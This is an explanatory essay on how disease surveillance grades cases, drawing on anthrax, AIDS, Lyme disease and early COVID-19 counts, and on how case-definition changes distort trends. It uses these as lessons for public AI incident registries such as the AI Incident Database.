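# Graded evidence in public AI incident registries: lessons from disease surveillance

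## How disease surveillance defines and grades a case

Public health surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of data about disease so that health officials can act on it. A public AI incident registry is a newer, similar kind of record, open to anyone, of events in which an artificial intelligence system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. The people who run either one have to decide whether to count an event, knowing that later evidence may show that it never happened or that something else caused it.

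US health officials faced this difficulty in public during the anthrax attacks of 2001. On 21 October, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported eight confirmed cases, in Florida, New York, New Jersey and Washington, D.C., and one unconfirmed case still under investigation (CDC 2001). Reporting the ninth case separately let CDC include someone who might well have had anthrax without adding them to a total that might then have shrunk within days. Its notice also defined a confirmed case as an illness compatible with anthrax, plus either the bacterium isolated from the patient or at least two supportive laboratory tests.

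A surveillance case definition is a fixed set of criteria for deciding what to count. Many definitions grade cases by the strength of the evidence, from suspected to probable to confirmed.

### Counting and diagnosing

A doctor's diagnosis serves a different purpose from a surveillance definition, and the two can disagree about the same patient. *Case Definitions for Public Health Surveillance* (Wharton, Chorba and colleagues, 1990), which gave the United States its first uniform criteria, describes an adolescent with inflammation of both testicles, a complication of mumps, at a school during a mumps outbreak. A doctor would diagnose mumps without waiting for a test, but under the surveillance definition of the time, the boy counted as a case only if a laboratory isolated the virus.

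A doctor diagnosing one patient can use any available evidence. An epidemiologist comparing case counts from two states needs both to have applied the same limited criteria, even where those criteria misclassify a particular patient. Before 1990, state health departments and individual practitioners often used different criteria for similar cases, according to CDC's *Case Definitions for Infectious Conditions Under Public Health Surveillance*, the 1997 successor to the first set of definitions.

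In the same document, CDC also separates counting cases from acting on them. Officials should often act to contain a disease before they have enough information to classify anyone, so a patient whose grade is still undecided can prompt a full response. This addresses the worry that requiring evidence for a grade will slow the response, but only if people keep the two decisions separate in practice.

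CDC's *Definition of Terms Used in Case Classification* (2008) defines a confirmed case as "a case that is classified as confirmed for reporting purposes", and its definitions of probable and suspected cases are just as circular. The grades therefore have almost no meaning apart from the criteria for each disease.

### Who writes the definitions

In the United States, state and territorial laws determine which diseases doctors and laboratories must report to health departments. States then voluntarily notify CDC of cases of conditions on a national list. According to CDC's *What is Case Surveillance?*, the list has about 120 conditions, and some 3,000 local health departments send reports of nearly 2.7 million cases a year through 60 state, territorial and other health departments.

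The case definitions come from the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE), the professional body of the epidemiologists who count the cases. A member drafts a position statement, which must "stand alone" according to CSTE's *Position Statements*. It must contain everything a health department needs to run surveillance for that disease, including a history of earlier revisions. Subject experts review the draft, then a committee, then the wider membership. State and territorial representatives vote at the annual meeting, with one vote per state or territory under CSTE's *2020 Interim Position Statement Process* (2020). CSTE's executive board can approve an urgent definition between meetings, but the definition lapses unless the next annual meeting ratifies it.

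Each statement also has a technical supplement that translates the prose into logic a computer can process. CSTE's *How to Read Sufficient/Necessary/One or More Notation* explains the code, in which S marks a criterion that is enough by itself, N marks one that must be present, and O marks a group from which at least one must be present. Two health departments with different software should therefore reach the same grade from the same facts.

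CDC publishes the result under the statement's number, which begins with the year. CSTE approved the current anthrax definition, 24-ID-01, in 2024, and it came into use in 2025. In a letter to state epidemiologists, *2025 changes to the National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System*, Michelle Lin of CDC (2025) explained that CSTE had widened the definition to cover every species of *Bacillus* that produces anthrax toxin and had added the signs of a newly recognised form called welder's anthrax.

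### How the criteria combine: anthrax

The anthrax definition that CDC publishes has the three kinds of criteria common to most infectious diseases, and one extra.

A patient meets the clinical criteria for anthrax with one fairly specific sign, such as pneumonia, fluid around the lungs or the characteristic skin sore, or with at least two vaguer signs, such as fever or cough. In both cases, there must be no more likely explanation. A death of unknown cause also qualifies if the organ damage fits anthrax.

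Laboratory evidence is either confirmatory or presumptive. It is confirmatory if a specialised laboratory grows the bacterium from a patient's sample, if the toxin's genes are found in the blood, or if antibodies rise fourfold in someone unvaccinated. Seeing bacteria of the right shape and stain under a microscope is only presumptive.

The third kind, which epidemiologists call linkage, is about exposure. The patient either handled or ate something that officials know or suspect was contaminated, or shared a workplace or other source of exposure with a person who has laboratory-confirmed anthrax. The extra criterion is a death certificate that lists anthrax as a cause of death or a contributing condition.

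| Grade | Any one of these combinations is enough |
|---|---|
| Suspected | Death certificate alone |
| Probable | Clinical criteria and presumptive laboratory evidence; death certificate and presumptive laboratory evidence; clinical criteria and an exposure link |
| Confirmed | Clinical criteria and confirmatory laboratory evidence; death certificate and confirmatory laboratory evidence |

Suppose a welder comes down with pneumonia and nothing else explains it. The clinical criteria are met, but alone they earn no grade at all, so the welder is not yet a case. If it turns out that a colleague in the same workshop has laboratory-confirmed anthrax, the welder becomes a probable case. A blood test that finds the toxin's genes makes the case confirmed. If the tests point to some ordinary pneumonia instead, there is now a more likely explanation, the clinical criteria fail, and the case drops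 out of the count. (The example is hypothetical but not far-fetched. *Welder's Anthrax Treated with Obiltoxaximab* describes a welding apprentice in Louisiana who fell ill in September 2024, the ninth documented case of this form.)

For anthrax, an exposure link can make a case probable but not confirmed. Experts decide separately for each disease how high a grade each kind of evidence can support. In the 1997 definitions, for example, a person with symptoms of foodborne botulism counted as a confirmed case, even without a test of their own, if they had eaten the same food as someone with laboratory-confirmed botulism.

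### Provisional records and missing grades

Laboratory results take time, so states send case records before they are complete. For the most alarming anthrax cases, such as those with no recognised source, CDC asks states to telephone within four hours of the patient meeting the criteria for a probable or confirmed case, and to send an electronic record by the next business day. If the case's grade later changes, the state reports the change by the next business day. For less urgent cases, states telephone within 24 hours and include the record in their next routine transmission.

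National figures follow the same pattern, with provisional counts every week and final ones once a year. For a disease as rare as anthrax, a single mistaken record would distort the table, and under Lin's letter CDC also checks each provisional notification with the state and its own specialists before publishing it. CDC's *Anthrax Case Report Form 2024* (2024) has one field for the grade and another for how officials determined it, which lets a later reader see what the grade is based on.

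Many diseases lack one or more of the grades. The 1990 and 1997 definitions of anthrax had only a "confirmed" grade. In Ireland, the Health Protection Surveillance Centre's (HPSC) *Anthrax (Bacillus anthracis)* has probable and confirmed cases and marks the grade below them as not applicable. CSTE also adds and removes grades as it learns how they work. In 2025 leprosy gained probable and suspected grades, while rubella lost its suspected grade. The next year, McIntyre's letter *2026 changes to the National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System* (2026) announced a new suspected grade for tularemia, a bacterial infection. It also announced the end of a "possible" category for the neurological, eye and ear complications of syphilis, because health departments had trouble applying it consistently. Grades that people apply inconsistently add noise to the count, which is a fair argument for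 having few of them.

### Sensitivity and positive predictive value

How good a definition is depends on its purpose, and two measures describe most of the trade-off. Sensitivity is the share of real events that a definition or registry captures, and positive predictive value is the share of recorded events that are real. *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, a 2001 CDC manual by German, Lee and colleagues, gives them as A/(A+C) and A/(A+B), where A is the number of real events recorded, B is the number of false events recorded, and C is the number of real events missed.

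The figures below are made up to illustrate a year in which 100 real events occurred and officials could have used either a loose or a strict definition.

| | Loose definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| Real events recorded (A) | 90 | 57 |
| False events recorded (B) | 60 | 3 |
| Real events missed (C) | 10 | 43 |
| Published count (A+B) | 150 | 60 |
| Sensitivity, A/(A+C) | 90% | 57% |
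| Positive predictive value, A/(A+B) | 60% | 95% |

Neither definition gives the true figure of 100. The loose one is still better for early warning, because it misses only 10 events while the strict one misses 43, and a missed case may infect others. However, it also produces 60 false leads that somebody has to investigate. German and colleagues mention states where a public health nurse promptly investigates every reported case of hepatitis A. If the predictive value is low there, nurses spend much of their time on people who don't have the disease. In a later framework for evaluating systems that try to detect outbreaks early, CDC warned that investigating false alarms can cost a lot, and that the usefulness of such systems was not yet established.

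A strict definition is better for comparing counts over time. If a burst of news coverage doubles the number of false reports next year while the number of real events stays at 100, the loose count rises 40%, from 150 to 210, while the strict count rises only from 60 to 63. If real events instead double to 200, a strict definition that still catches 57% of them will record 114, up from 57. It understates the number of real events in both years but still shows that they doubled. German and colleagues note that a system with low sensitivity can still track trends as long as its sensitivity stays reasonably constant.

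That condition is hard to meet, because greater awareness, a new diagnostic test or a change in how officials look for cases will each shift sensitivity. A strict definition keeps out false reports but does little to correct for changes in how hard people look for cases. A definition that relies on a laboratory test is especially vulnerable to changes in testing. If twice as many clinics start using the test, confirmed cases go up even if the disease is no more common.

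Grading cases lets a surveillance system apply both a loose definition and a strict one to the same records. For viral hemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, CSTE recommends that states notify CDC of both suspected and confirmed cases within 24 hours, or within four hours if someone may have released the virus deliberately. This gives officials early warning. Since 2025, CDC's published tables have included only confirmed cases, which makes the series steadier.

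Predictive value is also easier to measure than sensitivity. A surveillance office can calculate its predictive value from its own follow-up, by recording how many of the cases it investigated were real. Some systems keep the cases they rule out as a permanent category, which a later section covers. Measuring sensitivity requires a source outside the system, such as medical records, to identify the cases the system missed. This seems to be a bigger problem for AI incidents than for disease, because it is hard to name an outside record that covers AI harms in general.

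### From patients to AI incidents

The best-known public AI incident registry is the AI Incident Database, whose editors build its entries from news stories, court filings and other public documents. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, describe it as a record of publicly documented allegations and say that it does not independently judge every factual claim. They use "report" for one source document about an event and "incident record" for the registry's single entry for that event. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later opens an investigation, the regulator's notice is another report attached to the same incident. In 2024 the database held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or roughly four reports per incident (*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024). By May 2026 it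 held 6,173 reports (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*), though a count of reports mostly measures how much people wrote. The OECD makes a similar distinction in its AI incidents monitor, where several news articles can cover one event.

Disease surveillance also has to decide when a case is new. CDC counts a second case of anthrax in the same person only if they finished treatment, had a new exposure and then newly met the confirmatory laboratory criteria. CSTE has just lengthened, from 30 days to 90, the period it uses to distinguish a new case of campylobacteriosis, a gut infection, from an existing one. This change alone should slightly lower the count.

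A claim is unverified if nobody independent has checked it yet. It is contested if somebody has examined it, or an involved party has answered it, and informed parties disagree about it. Suppose a newspaper reports that a chatbot's advice led to an injury. The claim is unverified on the day of publication. If the company then produces its logs, and the injured person's lawyer argues that the logs are incomplete, the claim is contested. More checking will usually settle an unverified claim but may not settle a contested one.

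The anthrax grades deal with the first kind of doubt, where a sample is at the laboratory and the result will come. They have no grade for a lasting disagreement, and an AI registry would need one because companies and courts can dispute a claim. At present the AI Incident Database handles both kinds of doubt through wording. Atherton and McGregor recommend "allegedly" or "reportedly" for a claim that rests on a source or a pending lawsuit, and they keep "alleged" for wrongdoing in a case that was settled without any admission. So a claim nobody has investigated and one that two sides have disputed for years can carry the same adverb. A reader can probably tell them apart by opening the entry, but not when counting a thousand entries.

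Reclassification and definition change are also easy to confuse, since both can alter a total without any new cases occurring. Reclassification moves one record to another grade because the evidence about it changed, as when the welder's blood test came back. A definition change is a new rule that affects every later record and sometimes earlier ones. The anthrax definition that CDC (2010) published used the same grade names as today's, but the criteria have changed. A patient with a compatible illness and the toxin component called lethal factor in their blood was a probable case then and is a confirmed case now. Staining that finds the bacterium's antigens in tissue could confirm a case in 2010 but now supports only a probable one. A suspected case in 2010 was an illness that looked like anthrax with no laboratory or exposure evidence, whereas today it is one for which the only evidence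 is a death certificate.

A grade is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version of the definition produced it. When CSTE revised its definition of novel influenza A, the term for flu viruses new to humans, Lin told states by letter to use the new version from 29 September 2024 and not to reclassify older cases. That leaves a known break in series, where the counts before and after are not comparable. Regrading the older cases could have avoided the break, but only if their files contained the evidence the new definition required.

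The last distinction is between the event date, when something happened, and the record date, when the registry entered or changed its record of it. CSTE's *Core Case Notification Data Element Recommendations* (2025) lists separate fields for the date symptoms began, the date of diagnosis and the date a professional first noted the problem, all taken from a federal health data standard. Even a short gap can matter. In one study that German and colleagues cite, the typical case of shigellosis, a contagious gut infection, reached health officials 11 days after symptoms began, long enough for the infection to spread through two more rounds of people.

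With AI incidents the gap can be far longer, because an event may not become public until somebody sues. Atherton and McGregor date an incident by the harmful event itself where they can, then by the earliest known harm, then by a lawsuit or investigation, and only as a last resort by a publication date. They record the date on which an editor created the entry separately. A chart by event date will nearly always show a dip in the most recent months, because reports about those months are still coming in. A chart by record date can show a surge simply because editors cleared a backlog. Changes of grade also have record dates. If an event from March is confirmed in September, a chart by event date drawn in October will show a confirmed event in March, even though the registry did not list it as confirmed in June.

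## AIDS in 1993 and Lyme disease in 2022: broader definitions and sudden rises

In 1993, US health departments reported more than twice as many AIDS cases as in 1992. In 2022, they reported about two-thirds more Lyme disease cases than in an average year before the COVID-19 pandemic. Both rises followed a change in the case definition, and CDC attributed most of each rise to that change. CDC could estimate the AIDS trend without the change, but it could not do the same for Lyme disease because most of the new records lacked the clinical information that the old definition required.

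### Four definitions of AIDS

AIDS is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that destroys CD4 cells, the white blood cells that coordinate the immune response. As a patient's CD4 count falls, the patient becomes more likely to develop opportunistic illnesses, which are infections and cancers that a healthy immune system would hold off. CDC published its first definition of AIDS in September 1982, before anyone had identified the virus, so it had to count these illnesses instead. It defined a case as "a disease, at least moderately predictive of a defect in cell-mediated immunity" in a person with no other known reason for weak resistance. Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer, and *Pneumocystis* pneumonia accounted for most of the first 593 cases.

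In *Update on Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)*, CDC acknowledged that its case definition missed milder illness and might include some people whose immune systems were sound. In *AIDS*, their history of CDC's early response, Curran and Jaffe wrote that the narrow definition was crucial for identifying the epidemic but lacked sensitivity. CDC revised the definition three times in just over ten years, a much slower pace than the COVID-19 revisions of early 2020.

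| Year | What counted, or what the revision added |
|---|---|
| 1982 | An opportunistic illness from a fixed list, reliably diagnosed, with no other known cause of weak immunity |
| 1985 | More illnesses, such as widespread histoplasmosis (a fungal infection), if the patient tested positive for the virus; most patients with a negative test and normal immune-cell results no longer counted |
| 1987 | HIV-related dementia, severe wasting and other illnesses; presumptive diagnosis of seven illnesses, given a positive HIV test |
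| 1993 | A CD4 count below 200 per microlitre of blood (or under 14% of lymphocytes), tuberculosis of the lungs, recurrent pneumonia and invasive cervical cancer, all with laboratory-confirmed HIV |

CDC expected its 1985 revision of the AIDS case definition to reclassify fewer than 1% of the cases already on file. *Revision of the Case Definition of Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome for National Reporting* nevertheless committed the agency to keeping cases under the new definition distinguishable from cases under the old one, so that it could interpret trends consistently. This commitment mattered much more in 1993 than in 1985.

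In 1987, CDC began to accept presumptive diagnoses, in which a doctor identifies an illness from its typical signs without a confirming test. CDC (1987) estimated that doctors diagnosed 10–15% of patients with AIDS-related illnesses this way, and the older definition missed these patients. A presumptive diagnosis counted only alongside a positive HIV test, so strong evidence of the infection made up for weaker evidence of the illness. The effect was bound to vary by place. New York City and San Francisco had about a third of the country's AIDS patients, but fewer than 7% of their recent case reports included an HIV test result, compared with more than 60% elsewhere.

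The 1987 revision was also a substantial break. Of the 40,836 cases reported between September 1987 and December 1988, 29% met only the new criteria, according to *Evolution of the CDC's Case Definition of AIDS*, an appendix to a 1992 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

The same evidence can carry more weight once a better test is available, as happened with tuberculosis. In 1982, CDC said tuberculosis was too weakly linked to immune failure to count as AIDS. For people with a positive HIV test, tuberculosis outside the lungs qualified from 1987, and tuberculosis in the lungs from 1993.

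The CD4 criterion was the largest change because it let a low CD4 count qualify as AIDS without a listed illness, and many more people had low counts than had any illness on the list. Castro, Ward and colleagues argued in *1993 Revised Classification System for HIV Infection* that the old list reflected the epidemic less and less well because preventive drugs were delaying the illnesses on it. Among gay and bisexual men with AIDS, for example, the share with *Pneumocystis* pneumonia fell from 62% in 1988 to 46% in 1990. Even with an unchanged definition, the case count would therefore have increasingly reflected who was getting the drugs as well as how many people had advanced HIV disease.

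### What happened to the count

Castro and colleagues forecast that the new definition would raise the 1993 count by about 75%. CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition*, published in the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* (MMWR) in March 1994, reported an actual rise of 111% among people aged 13 and over, from 49,016 cases in 1992 to 103,500 in 1993. Of the 1993 cases, 55,432 (54%) met only the new criteria, and 91% of those qualified on the CD4 count alone. The other 48,068, which met an older definition, were 2% fewer than the 1992 total.

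Much of the jump was a backlog. Health departments could now report people whose CD4 counts had been low for some time, and they did so quickly. They reported 33,875 cases in the first quarter, up 178% from a year earlier, and 18,957 in the fourth, up 67%. Doctors had diagnosed 56% of the year's cases before 1993 began. A chart of cases by the date they were reported therefore shows a sharp peak in early 1993 that does not reflect a sudden wave of illness.

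The change also affected some states more than others. Among areas with more than 250 cases, the share of cases that met only the new criteria ranged from 35% in North Carolina to 71% in Colorado. A comparison of those two states in 1993 would partly have reflected how thoroughly each one tested people and collected the results.

CDC warned against treating the 2% fall in old-definition cases as the true trend. Once a low CD4 count was enough to report someone, a clinic might never report pneumonia that the patient also had or soon developed, even though it might have produced an old-definition case without the new criterion. Health workers following up a low count could also raise the old-definition total by finding an illness that qualified under the old definition and that nobody would otherwise have reported. In the first quarter of 1993, reports of these illnesses rose, which CDC attributed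 to changes in how health departments were looking for cases.

### Recording which criterion each case met

CDC could attempt this split because its records showed which definition each person met. If a case met more than one, CDC assigned it to the earliest (pre-1987, then 1987, then 1993). A person with *Pneumocystis* pneumonia and a low CD4 count was therefore grouped with the pre-1987 cases, and the 1993 group contained only people who met no earlier definition.

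The table below combines the two older groups from CDC's *U.S. HIV and AIDS cases reported through June 1997* (1997). It arranges cases by date of diagnosis, so the 1993 backlog does not inflate its counts in the same way.

| Date of diagnosis | Met an older definition | Met only the 1993 definition | Share meeting only the 1993 definition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| July 1993 to June 1994 | 38,540 | 34,184 | 47% |
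| July 1994 to June 1995 | 31,398 | 36,547 | 54% |
| July 1995 to June 1996 | 22,922 | 35,346 | 61% |

The count under the old definition fell 41% in two years, but CDC's adjusted estimates of the illnesses themselves rose from 57,900 in 1993 to 61,300 in 1995. Late reports explain a little of the difference, since about a fifth of cases took more than a year to reach CDC. Most of it probably comes from people who were first recorded with a low CD4 count and later fell ill without anyone updating their records. CDC noted that following patients for later illnesses took a lot of resources and that most health departments did not do it systematically.

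An AI registry could face the same problem if it had accepted only incidents with a court filing or an official investigation, and then began to accept incidents with a single news story. It could record which criterion each incident met, so that readers could separate the two groups. But editors who no longer needed a court filing or an investigation might stop looking for one, and the count under the stricter criterion would then fall even if such incidents were as common as before.

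### Estimating the older series

CDC responded by estimating when people whose cases were reported on a CD4 count alone would have developed an opportunistic illness. *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition* described the method in November 1994, and CDC gave a fuller account in 1997.

The calculation starts with people whose records show an opportunistic illness, and counts them in the month of that diagnosis. It then sorts everyone else by the month of their CD4 test and by narrow ranges of the result, such as 0 to 29 or 30 to 59. A CDC-sponsored study of people with HIV, the Adult/Adolescent Spectrum of Disease Project, supplied the proportion in each range who would receive a diagnosis of an opportunistic illness one month later, two months later and so on. Multiplying the number of people by these proportions gives the expected diagnoses in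 each later month. In symbols,

E(t) = O(t) + Σ N(r, s) × p(r, t − s)

where E(t) is the estimate for month t, O(t) is the number of illnesses actually recorded, N(r, s) is the number of people whose CD4 count was in range r in month s, and p is the proportion who fall ill after that many months. The sum covers every range and every earlier month. CDC also adjusted both parts for cases that had not reached it yet.

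As a made-up example, suppose that 1,000 people had counts between 30 and 59 in January, and that 4% of people in that range fall ill in the sixth month afterwards. We would then expect 40 of them to fall ill in July. The method can't identify which 40, so it can correct the total but not individual records.

In the 1994 version, the median time from the CD4 count to an opportunistic illness was 19 months. The adjusted estimates were 60,000 cases in 1992 and 62,000 in 1993, a rise of 3%, while the raw count more than doubled. The adjusted series still showed differences between groups, with estimated cases falling 1% among gay and bisexual men and rising 23% among people infected through heterosexual contact.

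The estimate assumes, among other things, that patients in the study progressed at about the same rate as the people in the national records. The 1994 method also ignored deaths that occurred before an opportunistic illness developed, which raised the estimate, and existing illnesses that had not been reported, which lowered it. CDC calculated that correcting both would raise the figures by only about 2% for 1992 and 3% for 1993. The later version accounted for deaths.

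The adjustment for late reports assumed that delays within each group of patients stayed the same. This assumption was a poor fit for 1993, when the median delay for people reported under the new criteria fell from nine months to four as the backlog cleared.

A more important limitation is that CDC could not fully remove the effect of the 1993 definition from the estimate. It had too little data to predict when people with the three newly added illnesses would develop one of the older ones, so it left them in. They made up 4% of the 1992 estimate and 8% of the 1993 estimate. Without them, the estimates are roughly 57,600 cases in 1992 and 57,000 in 1993, a small fall instead of a small rise. But this removes too many people, since some of them would have developed one of the older illnesses anyway. The safest conclusion is that the number of cases stayed about level and did not really double.

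The model assumed that HIV would keep progressing at the same speed, which eventually stopped being true. CDC's *Trends in AIDS Incidence*, published in September 1997, reported that the adjusted series fell 6% in 1996, the first calendar year in which it had not increased. CDC believed the true fall was probably larger, because the model did not yet account for how much longer patients on new combinations of HIV drugs would stay well. Among patients in the Spectrum of Disease project, the share taking these combinations had risen from 24% in late 1995 to 65% in late 1996.

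By then the adjustment was becoming unnecessary. Most people with HIV at the time reached a low CD4 count before they developed an opportunistic illness, so for most of them the new criterion only changed when they were counted as AIDS cases. The first years gained cases that would otherwise have been counted later. Later years also gained cases this way, but lost roughly as many that had already been counted. CDC reported in 1997 that the two curves had converged, and expected to compare years from about 1996 onwards without adjustment.

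### Whom the older definitions left out

One argument for accepting the break was that the older definitions had missed illness in women. CDC had based its 1982 list on the illnesses most common among the first known patients, who were mainly gay men and people who injected drugs. Women were 7% of the first 3,000 cases. Under the 1987 revision, which added illnesses and allowed presumptive diagnoses, women made up 15% of the people who met only the new criteria, compared with 9% of those who met an earlier definition. The earlier figures had therefore probably understated women's share of the epidemic.

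Reported cases rose 151% among women and 105% among men in 1993, but this is weaker evidence than it first appears because part of the gap existed under the old criteria. Under those criteria, cases rose 10% among women and fell 4% among men. Adding the new criteria multiplied the women's count by 2.3 and the men's by 2.1. Invasive cervical cancer accounted for only 151 cases. CDC did not change the definition for children under 13, and their cases rose 24%, from 783 to 968. Nearly all of these children had caught HIV from their mothers, which supports the view that AIDS among women was really increasing.

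The 1993 change also made the count more complete and often more timely. Of the people who met only the new criteria, 88% were alive when health departments reported them, compared with 66% of those who met an older definition. CDC pointed out that some people with the newly added conditions would otherwise have died without being counted. However, the change required several years of statistical adjustments.

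### Lyme disease and the 2022 rule

Lyme disease is a bacterial infection that people catch from ticks, and it often begins with a spreading red rash. Laboratories test mainly for antibodies, which take time to appear and can persist for months or years after treatment.

Until 2022, classifying a Lyme disease case required clinical information, usually with a laboratory result. Someone had to contact the doctor or find the medical records, which became unmanageable in states with thousands of positive tests. Some states, including New York and Massachusetts, adopted their own methods. These differences made states hard to compare and kept many cases out of the national figures.

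From 1 January 2022, CSTE and CDC divided the country into high- and low-incidence jurisdictions for Lyme disease. A jurisdiction is high-incidence if it has reported at least 10 confirmed cases per 100,000 people for three years, and 15 states and Washington, D.C. met that threshold in 2022. These places now report cases on laboratory evidence alone. Elsewhere, health departments must still collect clinical information, and a probable case now requires objective signs of infection.

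*Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition* (Kugeler, Earley and colleagues, MMWR, 2024) compared the first year under this rule with the average for 2017 to 2019. It excluded 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic had disrupted reporting.

| Jurisdiction | Yearly average, 2017–2019 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Massachusetts | 144 | 5,052 | +3,408% |
| New York | 4,345 | 16,798 | +287% |
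| West Virginia | 735 | 2,470 | +236% |
| New Jersey | 4,237 | 5,897 | +39% |
| Pennsylvania | 10,369 | 8,413 | −19% |
| All high-incidence jurisdictions | 34,557 | 59,734 | +73% |
| All low-incidence jurisdictions | 2,561 | 2,817 | +10% |
| United States | 37,118 | 62,551 | +69% |

The pattern across states is the best evidence that the new definition caused most of the rise. New York and Massachusetts together account for 68% of the national increase, and both had departed from the usual method before 2022. A real increase in Lyme disease would be unlikely to be so concentrated in the two states whose reporting changed most. Without them, the national rise is about 25%, and it is harder to say how much of that the new definition explains.

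The rule became stricter in low-incidence areas, and median incidence there fell 24%. The total still rose because of increases in a few states, including Michigan and Ohio. The looser laboratory rule did not apply in those states, so the disease may really have spread there, which would explain part of the increases.

Incidence rose only 11.5% among children aged 5 to 9 but more than doubled among people aged 75 to 79. Kugeler and colleagues suggested that older people may be tested more, have more infections that have spread through the body, or more often have antibodies from an infection years earlier. Counting such old infections would lower the count's positive predictive value. According to Scientific American's *Spike in Lyme Disease Cases Reflects More Accurate Surveillance*, CDC thought they were probably a small fraction of the total.

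The laboratory rule also misses some real cases, because a patient with an early rash may not have detectable antibodies yet. Health departments used to learn about some of these patients directly from doctors. Losing those reports could explain part of the fall in places like Pennsylvania, though Kugeler and colleagues did not test that.

They could not rule out changes in testing either. The Food and Drug Administration cleared a more sensitive testing method for early illness in 2019, which may have raised the count. But some health departments had trouble recognising the new results in their computer systems, which would have lowered it. Neither effect seems likely to explain a thirty-fivefold rise in Massachusetts.

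Even the higher count is far from complete. CDC estimates from insurance claims that about 476,000 people a year are treated for Lyme disease, although some may not have it. CDC's *Lyme Disease Surveillance and Data* now puts reported cases at more than 80,000 a year. The same definition already applied in 2022, so something else must explain the growth since then, such as more disease, more testing or better handling of laboratory results.

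### Why the old Lyme series cannot be rebuilt

The 1993 AIDS definition added a new criterion and kept the older ones. Health departments still recorded many of the illnesses in the older criteria, though less completely, and CDC had a separate study that linked CD4 counts to later illness. CDC could therefore sort cases by criterion and estimate how many of those illnesses went unrecorded.

In high-incidence areas, the Lyme rule instead removed the need to ask about symptoms. A laboratory-only record contains a positive test, but it may not show whether the patient had a rash, an inflamed joint or no symptoms. Records included the date illness began for 68% of cases in 2017 to 2019 and for under 5% in 2022. Nobody can apply the old definition to these laboratory-only records, because they lack the facts it depends on. Nobody can apply the new definition to the earlier national data either,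 because those data omit many people who had only a positive test.

A state could estimate how many of its positive tests would have met the old definition by investigating a sample under both rules, a form of double coding. That would require some of the clinical follow-up that health departments gave up because they could not keep pace with it. Kugeler and colleagues concluded that the new rule makes high-incidence states easier to compare with one another but prevents detailed comparison with earlier years.

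## COVID-19 in early 2020: a definition revised several times during one epidemic

China's National Health Commission issued seven versions of its COVID-19 case definition between 15 January and 3 March 2020. The AIDS and Lyme disease definitions each applied for years, but some of these versions lasted only a few days, while infections were doubling roughly once a week.

### What each version required

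*Impact of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve* (Tsang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) translates the criteria from the official guidelines. The table below simplifies that translation. The "three signs" are fever, pneumonia on a chest image and a blood count typical of a viral infection. PCR is a test that detects the virus's genetic material.

| Version | Link to a known source | Symptoms and imaging | Laboratory test to confirm |
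|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (15 January) | Travel to Wuhan or exposure to its markets | All three signs, and no improvement after three days of antibiotics | Genome sequencing |
| 2 (18 January) | Time in Wuhan, contact with a sick person from Wuhan, or part of a cluster | All three signs | Sequencing or PCR |
| 3 (22 January) | As version 2 | As version 2 | As version 2 |
| 4 (27 January) | Also other areas with sustained local spread | Any two signs | Sequencing or PCR |
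| 5 (4 February), outside Hubei | Also communities with reported cases; no link needed with all three signs | Any two signs with a link; respiratory symptoms could replace fever | Sequencing or PCR |
| 5 (4 February), Hubei | None needed | Fever or respiratory symptoms, and the blood count; pneumonia on an image made the case "clinically diagnosed" | Sequencing or PCR for "confirmed", none for "clinically diagnosed" |
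| 6 (18 February) | One set of rules for the whole country | "Clinically diagnosed" removed | Required for every confirmed case |
| 7 (3 March) | Clearer definition of a cluster | No major change | Antibody tests also accepted |

Version 1 worked for finding cases that travellers had carried out of Wuhan, but it could not detect local spread elsewhere. Someone who had never been to Wuhan and caught the virus from a neighbour in Shanghai did not qualify, however ill they were. According to HKU School of Public Health's *Revisions in the case definitions in mainland China* (2020), Version 4 no longer required pneumonia because doctors had recognised that some infections were mild.

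The commission did not publish the first two versions of the case definition when it issued them, so outsiders could not know which definition the mid-January counts were based on. Tsang and colleagues never found the definition that officials in Wuhan had used for the first 41 confirmed cases.

### The jump of 12 February

Version 5 added a grade used only in Hubei, the province that contains Wuhan. Doctors there could classify a suspected patient as clinically diagnosed if a chest scan showed pneumonia, without a positive test. Hospital laboratories can run only a limited number of tests a day, which limits how many cases they can confirm. Once the count reaches that limit, it reflects laboratory capacity more than the spread of the disease.

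The change also had a medical purpose. Wang Guiqiang, an infectious disease specialist in Beijing, told reporters that some patients couldn't wait for a conclusive result before being treated. China Daily's *Discrepancy in coronavirus case counting due to statistical change* (2020) reports that Hubei had to count these patients as confirmed so that they would receive the same standard of treatment as confirmed cases. Because the grade affected care as well as the count, a change meant to help patients also disrupted the statistics.

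Although the grade dated from 4 February, Hubei only added it to its confirmed total on 12 February. The National Health Commission's *Feb 13* (2020) briefing listed 15,152 new confirmed cases for that day, including 13,332 clinical diagnoses in Hubei. This total was more than seven times the 2,022 new cases in the previous day's issue of the World Health Organization's daily *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020), though the 1,820 laboratory-confirmed cases within it were about a tenth fewer than that earlier figure.

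Mike Ryan, WHO's emergencies director, attributed the increase largely to the change in how cases were diagnosed and reported. Health Policy Watch's *Sharp Overnight Increase In Chinese COVID-19 Cases; Heightened Concerns About Pandemic* quotes him as saying that some of the cases dated back days or even weeks.

### How WHO displayed the two groups

WHO first kept the two groups apart and then merged them.

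| Date of WHO report | Cases in WHO's headline figure for China | New | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 12 February | Laboratory-confirmed | 2,022 | 44,730 |
| 13 February | Laboratory-confirmed | 1,820 | 46,550 |
| 14 February | Laboratory-confirmed, with clinical diagnoses in a separate column | 1,998 | 48,548 |
| 17 February | Both groups together | 2,051 | 70,635 |
| 20 February | Both groups together | 399 | 74,675 |

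On 13 February, WHO asked China when the clinically diagnosed cases had occurred and whether they had previously been suspected cases. With the answers, WHO could have assigned the cases to the right dates and worked out how many were new to the surveillance system and how many had only changed grade.

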